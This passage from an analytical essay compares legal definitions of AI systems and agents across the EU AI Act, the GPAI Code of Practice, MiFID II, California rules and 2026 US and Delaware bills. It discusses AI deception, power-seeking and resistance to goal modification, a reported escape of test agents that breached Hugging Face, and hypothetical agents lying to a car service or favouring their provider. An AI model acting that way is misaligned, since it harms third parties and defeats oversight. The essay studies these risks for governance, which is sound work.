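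The guidelines also don't explain how to tell AI expert systems from non-AI ones. Paragraph 39 calls early medical expert systems a prominent example of AI, while paragraph 55 refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" that rely on predefined rules.

### The dispute over logistic regression

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organization, makes three objections to the guidelines in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It was responding to the February 2025 version, but the July text keeps the passages it criticizes.

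The first concerns logistic regression, a statistical method that turns a weighted sum into a probability. Suppose a benefits office uses past cases to estimate the chance that a claim contains an error, and the fitted formula is:

chance of an error = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(3 − number of recent address changes))

A claimant who hasn't moved scores about 5%, and one who has moved three times scores 50%. The office might investigate everyone above 40%. The formula fits on one line, but its numbers came from data, and people who move often may do so because they are poor.

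Paragraph 42 gives linear and logistic regression as examples of well-established methods. A developer could take this to mean that the benefits office has no AI system. ICCL argues that the exclusion applies only when someone uses regression to make other computations more efficient. It relies on paragraph 45, which contrasts improving a system's computing performance with adjusting its model for making decisions. The benefits formula is a model for making decisions, and the Act lists eligibility for public assistance among its high-risk uses.

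That reading fits the purpose of the Act better than a blanket exclusion of regression would. But the guidelines leave the question open, because paragraph 49 separately excludes any system whose performance a "basic statistical learning rule" can achieve. The paragraph's examples are all averages, which suggests that the exclusion was meant for systems simpler than the benefits formula, but its wording is broader than the examples.

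ICCL's second objection is that the guidelines contradict the recital they interpret. The recital says that a system's capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling. The guidelines say that some optimization models have the capacity to infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. These statements conflict unless "infer" means something different in each. The Commission says that these systems infer only "in a narrow manner", but that qualification is not in the recital.

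ICCL calls it bizarre to exclude a method because of its age or performance. It also points out that the guidelines describe explicit objectives in terms of optimizing a cost function, yet exclude systems for mathematical optimization.

The Commission's approach has considerable merit. The Act required it to separate AI from simpler software, but the recital gave it only general language for doing so. Without exclusions, an employer who ranked job applicants by averaging their test scores in a spreadsheet might have the same duties as one who used a neural network. The Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically and says no complete list of AI systems is possible.

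Long use is weak evidence, but it has some value because engineers usually know how an old method fails, and the guidelines treat age only as an indication. However, age is only loosely related to this kind of understanding, since neural networks also date from the 1950s.

Finally, the Commission points out that the Act imposes no duties on most AI systems. If a route planner is wrongly counted as AI, its developer has little or nothing extra to do. But if the benefits formula is wrongly excluded, claimants could lose the Act's protections in a kind of decision that it classifies as high-risk. Doubtful cases in high-risk fields should therefore count as AI systems, while the classification makes little difference in other fields.

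### Human oversight under Article 14

The Act's strictest rules apply to particular uses. Article 5 bans certain practices, Article 50 requires disclosure that some systems are AI, and a longer set of requirements applies to high-risk systems. The Commission says the "vast majority" of AI systems fall under none of these rules. Article 4 still requires providers and deployers of any AI system to support their staff's understanding of AI, but since the 2026 amendment they need not guarantee any particular level of it.

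Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, and disregard the output or stop the system. At the benefits office, a clerk would be able to see why a claimant had scored 50% and decide against an investigation.

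Article 14 mainly requires oversight of outputs. A clerk who notices that every flagged claimant has recently moved may ask what the formula rewards, but the article doesn't require anyone to find out what a system would try to achieve in situations that haven't come up.

The five test cases show how little the definition decides by itself:

| System | AI system under the guidelines? | Does Article 14 apply? |
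|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a written rule | No | No |
| Ordinary route planner | Probably not | No |
| Chess engine with a written scoring rule | No | No |
| Chess engine with a learned scoring rule | Probably | No |
| Driverless car | Yes | Not directly |
| Language-model travel agent | Yes | Not in ordinary use |

The guidelines use self-driving cars as an example of AI that handles a "practically infinite number of possible situations". But the Act leaves motor vehicles largely to the EU's vehicle legislation, so Article 14 doesn't bind carmakers directly. New rules under that legislation must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account.

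The Act does not list booking travel as a high-risk use. The travel agent's provider must still make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, so a car service that received the agent's message during the taxi strike should know that an AI sent it. If an employer used the same model to screen job applicants, the high-risk requirements would apply, even though the model's weights and any tendency to lie would be the same.

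None of the high-risk requirements apply yet, because the 2026 amendment postponed them when technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The starting date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as employment and public benefits, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems of a type already on the market before the requirements apply do not have to meet them until their design changes significantly. A developer who retrains a system on new data without changing anything else could argue that the design is the same, even though retraining can change what the system pursues.

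### Propensities in the Code of Practice

The EU comes closest to examining goals in its rules for general-purpose AI models, which are separate from its rules for AI systems. A provider whose model poses "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), written by groups that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues chaired, sets out one way to do this in its Safety and Security chapter. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the law.

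The chapter sorts many sources of risk into capabilities, propensities and affordances. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as find security flaws or make long plans. Propensities are its "inclinations or tendencies" to behave in certain ways. Affordances include its access to tools and how closely people supervise it. The Scientist AI paper, which Bengio also worked on, similarly divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances.

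The code lists ten propensities, beginning with "misalignment with human intent". Others include a tendency to manipulate or deceive, "lawlessness", and collusion with other AI systems. The eighth, which mentions goals explicitly, is "goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to goal modification, or "power-seeking".

The quotation marks around "goal-pursuing" are in the original, and the glossary doesn't define the term. Read literally, it would cover a travel agent that keeps trying to book the train its user asked for, or even a route planner. Resistance to goal modification is more useful to look for because it has a fairly clear test. Developers can tell a model that they are about to change its goal and see whether it tries to stop them. The code also makes "loss of control" one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and defines it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct,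 modify, or shut down a model".

A signatory has some discretion over how far it considers a model's propensities. Its evaluations must assess the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", so not every evaluation has to cover propensities. It must then define risk levels that help determine whether the model is acceptable. These must refer to capabilities and "may additionally" refer to propensities.

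If two models are equally good at breaking into computers but only one has ever tried to leave its test environment, a level based on capabilities alone would be the same for both. The difference can still affect the signatory's decision, because the signatory must consider everything it learned from its analysis. But no written threshold would require it to act on that difference.

One reason to give capabilities priority is that the levels have to be measurable, and it is easier to count successful break-ins than to find a tendency that a model may conceal, as the AuditBench results showed. Another is that a criminal can misuse a model that has no harmful tendencies.

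Signatories have to give the Commission's AI Office a written account of how they intend each model to behave. It must state the model's principles, how the model should rank conflicting instructions, and which topics it should refuse. It must also include the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user writes anything. Overseers can then compare the model's behavior with a written text, which a language model otherwise lacks. If the account forbids deceiving third parties, for example, a model that tells one about a false medical emergency has clearly violated it.

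Such a text is useful only if it is complete and the company uses it. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* proposes checking this with questions such as whether the company has supplied the system prompts for all its products that contain the model, and whether those prompts are largely inconsistent with ones outsiders have extracted. GovAI also looks at how a specification treats user instructions and outside data, which matters for an AI travel agent that might find a hidden command in an email.

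The code gives outside evaluators unusually good access for investigating propensities. After release, signatories must let an adequate number of evaluators test the model free of charge and read its written reasoning where it exists. They must also provide a version with the fewest safety measures, which could reveal a tendency that those measures hide. A signatory need not provide this access for a model that it shows to be similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and have no "known" difference, in propensities or otherwise, that would foreseeably raise the risk. The word "known" weakens this test, because a company that has looked less carefully at a model's tendencies will know of fewer differences.

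The AI Office receives at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, along with any record that materially affected the company's understanding of a risk. If a model deceives someone in 1% of test runs, five random samples have about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of including one of those runs, while 300 samples would have about a 95% chance. The Office can ask for more, but only if it has reason to suspect that something is missing.

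Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules behind the code by demanding documents, running its own evaluations and requesting corrections. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that access to such evidence is necessary but not enough, because companies still decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. This is especially a problem for propensities, since a company that stops after a hundred runs without seeing the behavior may report the same result as one that stops after ten thousand.

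These rules apply to very few companies. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In a statement reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, the chairs of the safety chapter said they had written it assuming that about 5 to 15 providers would be affected. Whether a provider is covered depends on how capable its model is and how much computing went into it, not on any of the four criteria for separating agents from other optimizers. The chapter is not aimed at the company that adds a payment card and booking tools to someone else's model. The model's provider is supposed to take foreseeable tools into account, but it may never see the combination that the traveler uses.

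## Legal definitions based on what a system does

The EU's definition of an AI system depends partly on how a program reaches its output, which is why the chess program and the benefits formula were hard to classify. Other rules depend on what a program decides or carries out, so a lawyer can apply them without knowing whether the program learned from data. Financial regulators have used such a rule for years.

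### Who sets the terms of a trade

MiFID II, the EU's 2014 directive on financial markets, has special rules for algorithmic trading, which it defines as trading in which a computer algorithm "automatically determines individual parameters of orders" with limited or no human intervention. These parameters include whether to place an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterward. The definition excludes any system "only used for the purpose of routing orders" to trading venues. The UK kept this definition, and the FCA Handbook's *algorithmic trading* entry lists the other exclusions, such as systems that only confirm orders.

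Suppose a trader wants to buy 10,000 shares for at most €20 each. A simple router sends the whole order to an exchange without changing it, so it falls outside the EU definition of algorithmic trading. A more elaborate router sends 6,000 to one exchange and 4,000 to another. If the second exchange fills only 1,000, the router redirects the remaining 3,000 elsewhere. *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2022), from the EU's markets regulator ESMA, counts both the splitting and the redirecting as algorithmic trading, because the program has changed the size of an order or managed it after submission.

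ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is non-binding guidance for national supervisors, keeps this line but makes it less clear. A "smart" router counts as algorithmic trading if it determines anything other than the venue. Yet the briefing also lists choosing a venue by cost, speed or quality of execution, "beyond simple routing", among the activities that can make trading algorithmic. A router that leaves the order whole but compares prices on five exchanges before choosing one, much as a route planner compares routes, could fit either passage.

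ESMA treats trading as algorithmic even if a trader authorizes each order before it goes out, because the algorithm has still set the price or the quantity. On its reading, human involvement takes a system outside the definition only if people determine every parameter. An EU regulation that supplements MiFID II supports a strict reading. According to Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, which reproduces the UK version, human intervention is limited or absent if an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing an order.

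A program that only informs a trader of an opportunity is outside the definition, as long as no algorithm then executes the trade. If a program fills in an order for 10,000 shares at €19.80 and the trader clicks to submit it, the trade is algorithmic. But if the trader reads the same figures in the program's report and types them into an empty form, the trade apparently isn't, even though the program influenced it just as much.

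Firms covered by the definition have to test their algorithms before using them and again after any material change. ESMA suggests treating the retraining of a machine learning component as such a change, which is stricter than the AI Act's rule on design changes. Firms also remain responsible for algorithms they bought. These duties are mostly oversight of outputs. ESMA defines a trading strategy as decision logic that "autonomously pursues a defined trading objective", but the firm defines that objective, and a trained component may have learned a different one.

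The definition works fairly well because an order has only a few parameters. A lawmaker could write a similar list for travel bookings, including the fare, the date and the number of seats. An AI travel agent that chose any of these would be covered even if its user approved every payment. But the list would leave out much of what such an agent does. For example, an agent that falsely told a car service about a medical emergency would not be setting any term of a booking.

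### When a spreadsheet makes the decision

California's privacy agency also considers whether a human or a machine decides, but in decisions about people. Its rules on automated decision-making cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. The rules took effect on January 1, 2026. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including those about loans, housing, education, jobs and health care, have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the requirements for it.

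The rules exclude a list of ordinary software, including calculators, databases, spellcheckers and spreadsheets, but only if the software doesn't replace human decision-making. Suppose a lender uses a spreadsheet to divide each applicant's monthly debt payments by their monthly income. Someone who pays $900 out of $2,500 scores 36%. The exclusion applies if a loan officer reads this figure along with the rest of the file and then decides, but the rules cover the spreadsheet if the lender automatically rejects everyone above 35%. The European Commission's guidelines would probably treat the formula as basic data processing in both cases.

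Under California's rules, a lender falls outside the rules only if the loan officer knows how to interpret the spreadsheet's output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. California therefore gives weight to human review, while ESMA does not. ESMA's approach is easier to enforce because a supervisor can often see from a firm's records which program set a price. It is harder to find out whether a loan officer really considered a file, since never overruling the spreadsheet could mean that the officer was inattentive or that the spreadsheet was right each time.

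SB 903, a California measure introduced in 2026, lets an AI score a screening questionnaire but not decide what the score means. On a depression questionnaire with nine answers worth 0 to 3 points each, for example, a program could add up the answers and report a total of 14, but could not conclude that the patient needed treatment. The distinction is sensible because anyone can check the addition, while the right conclusion depends on the patient. It is harder to apply if the program prints "moderate" beside every total from 10 to 14, since the label could be part of the scoring or an interpretation of the score.

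### AI agents in the texts of 2026

Neither MiFID II nor California's rules on automated decisions needed to define an AI agent. In 2026, several governments and public bodies wrote about agents by name, but they identified them by different features.

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released as a discussion draft in June, would give people the right to have software act for them on large online platforms, meaning those with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. It defines a "custodial user agent" as a software-based agent that a user has "expressly authorized", in a documented, limited and revocable way, to interact with such a platform on the user's behalf. The definition depends on the user's permission and doesn't mention planning, learning or goals. It also uses the word "agent" without explaining it.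 Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21, and according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it then went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

Sen. Mark Warner's office used a much broader description when it announced the draft. *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026) describes an AI agent as a system that can perceive its environment, make decisions and act "autonomously or according to preestablished rules in pursuit of a defined goal". Even a thermostat fits this description. The draft's own definition excludes thermostats because it covers only systems that people authorize to shop for them online.

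A definition based on permission has a different gap, because it leaves out agents that act without permission. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment meant to be isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that about 700 agents carried out the attack. No user had authorized them to deal with Hugging Face, so they would not have been custodial user agents. Warner's draft lets platforms refuse access to agents whose providers haven't registered, but this helps only against agents that request access.

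Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler wrote the Stop Rogue AI Act to address AI agents that nobody has authorized. The bill, which Gottheimer's office announced on September 9 in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for finding agents on a network, verifying who built them, monitoring them and cutting off their access. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would be voluntary for most organizations, though the bill would push federal contractors to meet them.

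The sponsors' announcement doesn't define an agent. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) describes agents as able to perform tasks, make decisions and interact with computer systems "with limited human involvement". The standards would need a more exact definition, because the bill calls for organizations to keep an inventory of every agent on their systems. Suppose a hospital runs 3,000 scheduled scripts and five language-model agents. Depending on the definition, it would have to list either five programs or 3,005, and a security team could easily overlook the five agents in the longer list.

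The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated June 2, would create a type of company called an "artificial intelligence company", managed by an AI agent and with a person or an ordinary company as its only owner. The agent must be software that perceives its environment, makes autonomous decisions, and acts to implement "specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision or intervention". Companies could use this form only in a supervised trial of up to two years. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reports that the state legislature would not consider the draft until 2027.

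The word "predetermined" causes trouble if read strictly, because nobody fully determines a language-model agent's goals in advance. Training fills the gaps in a request. On a strict reading, an agent that began to pursue a learned objective of its own would no longer count as an AI agent under the draft, just when the rules mattered most. A court would more likely look at what the owner set the agent up to do.

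In January 2026, Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for organizations that deploy AI agents. It describes agents as usually having some ability to plan and act independently over several steps toward a goal the user has set. NIST has also been working on standards for agents, separately from the Gottheimer–Lawler bill. When it requested comments on agent security in January, it described an agent system as at least one generative AI model and software that gives the model tools to act at its own discretion.

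| Text | Operative words or idea | Main feature | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Senate draft (Warner) | "expressly authorized by a user" | The user's permission | Discussion draft, then a bill |
| Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office on the Stop Rogue AI Act | "agents behaving outside their approved limits" | Presence on a network; no definition in the announcement | Bill |
| Delaware House of Representatives draft | "specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision or intervention" | Pursuit of goals and lack of supervision | Draft, not yet introduced |
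| Singapore's framework | Planning and acting over several steps toward a user's goal | Planning and pursuit of goals | Voluntary guidance |
| NIST's request for comments | A generative model with tools for discretionary action | Tool use | Early work on voluntary standards |

Some of these differences are reasonable, because the texts have different purposes. A platform deciding whether to let software into a customer's account needs to know who authorized the software more than whether it plans ahead. A security team needs to know what tools the software has. Problems arise if a lawmaker copies a definition from one of these texts into a rule with a different purpose.

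### A route planner, a driverless car and a travel agent

MiFID II and California's rules on automated decisions cover none of these three systems in ordinary use, because none of them trades securities or decides who gets a loan or a job. The definitions of an agent give more varied results:

| Definition | Route planner | Driverless car | Language-model travel agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's draft | No | No | Yes, on a large platform with the user's authorization |
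| Delaware's draft | Probably not | Probably | Yes, unless people routinely supervise it |
| Singapore's framework | Probably not | Unclear | Yes |
| NIST's description | No | Usually not | Yes |

Every definition can include the travel agent, so that example doesn't help in choosing among them. Most exclude the route planner because it does nothing beyond displaying a route. But a displayed route can have large effects when hundreds of drivers follow it, as the residential street example showed.

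A driverless car meets Delaware's definition almost word for word, because it perceives its surroundings, decides how to steer, and pursues a destination that its passenger chose. Warner's draft and NIST's description generally leave it out, because it doesn't book anything on a platform and its driving software need not include a generative model. A rule written for "AI agents" in NIST's sense would therefore miss a system whose learned priorities can kill someone, though this may not matter much because other laws already cover driverless cars.

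The Stop Rogue AI Act can't go in the table until someone settles its definition. A car company would presumably want to inventory an agent that could send new software to its vehicles, but would gain little by listing every car.

### A script that buys tickets

A broad definition can include programs whose goals nobody needs to investigate. Suppose a commuter writes a twenty-line script that checks a railway's website and buys a ticket as soon as the price drops below €40, even if the commuter is asleep. The script implements a specific, predetermined goal without routine supervision, so it is an AI agent under Delaware's definition. It is not an agent in NIST's sense because it has no generative model, and it would probably fall outside Singapore's description because it doesn't plan.

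Under Warner's draft, the result depends on whether "software-based agent" includes a simple script. If it does, and the railway runs a large enough platform in the United States, the commuter becomes a regulated provider, because the draft's definition includes users who operate an agent only for themselves. Providers have to register with the Federal Trade Commission before their agents can use the platform's special interface. Registration might require only the commuter's statement that the script complies, but it would still be a strange requirement for a program whose whole objective is the number 40 in one line of its code.

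The harm from such a mistake depends on the duties that come with the label. The draft requires agents to keep records of their actions and not to benefit themselves at the user's expense. A ticket script can meet these duties with a log file, while investigating its goals would take far more work and reveal nothing new.

Delaware's draft may give owners an unusual incentive to have their software count as an agent. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, its principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that companies would join the trial to test an autonomous business while the owner was protected from liability. To get that protection, a company could stop supervising its software so that it meets the definition, or describe an ordinary script as a manager. The draft has some safeguards against this: a committee must approve each application, the company must hold a minimum amount of capital, and the owner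 must be able to shut the agent down.

### A click on "approve"

A definition that requires a lack of human supervision can also be too narrow. Suppose an AI travel assistant searches 400 fares, drafts two emails, and then asks its user only to approve a €62 train at 17:10. The user approves, having seen one of the fares and neither email. Read literally, Delaware's definition of an AI agent may still exclude this product if it always asks first, though it could have the same model, tools and learned tendencies as one that never asks.

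ESMA's reading of MiFID II would close this gap, because the software chose the train and the price. California's test would close it too, unless the user had reviewed the relevant information and could change the choice. Almost no user would review enough to count as the decision-maker, because people buy such a product to avoid comparing 400 fares.

A simple approval arguably deserves some credit. A person who glances at each payment will notice a ticket for the wrong city or a fare of €6,200, and a developer has less reason to include that step if it makes no legal difference. A rule could give this credit through the duties it imposes instead of through its scope. The travel agent would count as an agent either way, but one that asked before each payment could have a higher spending limit or less frequent audits. The credit should cover only what the user could see, so approving the train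 would have no bearing on the two emails.

A company can also avoid a definition by changing how its software connects to other systems. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Warner's bill is written for agents that use a separate interface and doesn't address an agent that controls the user's own browser and acts as the user. That agent's clicks may look much like a person's to the platform. Developers can often give an agent both routes, so a duty that applies to only one may push products toward the other.

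### The law of agency

The legal scholar Noam Kolt approaches AI agents through the law of agency, the body of law about people who act on behalf of others. A principal, the person who hires a human agent, can't specify everything in advance and must leave some decisions to the agent. This creates well-known problems. The agent usually knows more than the principal about what is going on, and may use this discretion badly, favor their own interests, or pass the work on to someone else.

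Kolt argues that AI agents raise the same problems, but that the usual remedies work less well on them. Principals pay human agents for good results, watch what they do, and dismiss or sue them for disloyalty. An AI system has no salary or reputation to protect as a person does. It may also make decisions in ways that people can't interpret, and act too quickly and on too large a scale for them to follow. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal arrangements that make agents' activities visible, assign liability for the harm they do, and take account of people other than the user.

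This argument suggests asking how much discretion someone has given the system. The route planner and the ticket script have almost none, because their objectives are fully specified before they start. A driverless car has a lot of discretion about how to drive but very little about what the trip is for. The travel agent must decide how much its user would pay, which meetings can move and what it may tell other people, so it is much closer to a human employee on an errand.

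The comparison has limits. A human agent who breaches a duty can pay damages, but software owns nothing, so someone else has to pay. Courts also have centuries of experience deciding what a human agent had authority to do. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than they expected. Warner's bill doesn't settle whether the booking binds the user, or how the user, the hotel, the platform and the agent's provider should divide the loss.

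Delaware's draft presumes that an AI agent intended every act it took, along with any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably have foreseen. If an AI company's agent got a car during the taxi strike by inventing a medical emergency, and a sick person had to wait, that person's lawyer would not have to discover whether the agent lied to get the car or out of a verbal habit left by training. This is a practical way to assign responsibility after an accident, but it doesn't help the developer prevent the next one, which still requires finding the cause.

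Warner's draft borrows more directly from the law of agency. A custodial user agent must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It must not benefit itself to the user's detriment, act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations, or hand its authority to another agent without specific permission. No contract can waive these duties. Most of them protect the user, but the lie to the car service helps the user. The draft lets a platform block an agent that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity", but a single lie may not meet that standard. Kolt's concern for people other than the user is most relevant here.

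A duty of loyalty can also give someone a legal reason to examine a system's goals. Suppose an AI travel agent keeps booking a hotel that pays the agent's provider a commission. Each booking may look reasonable, because the hotel is clean and the price is fair. An investigator could send the agent the same request many times and move the commission to an equally good hotel halfway through. If the agent then switches to that hotel, it is probably serving its provider. This is a version of the test for adaptation. The records that Warner's draft requires would help the investigator decide which requests to repeat.
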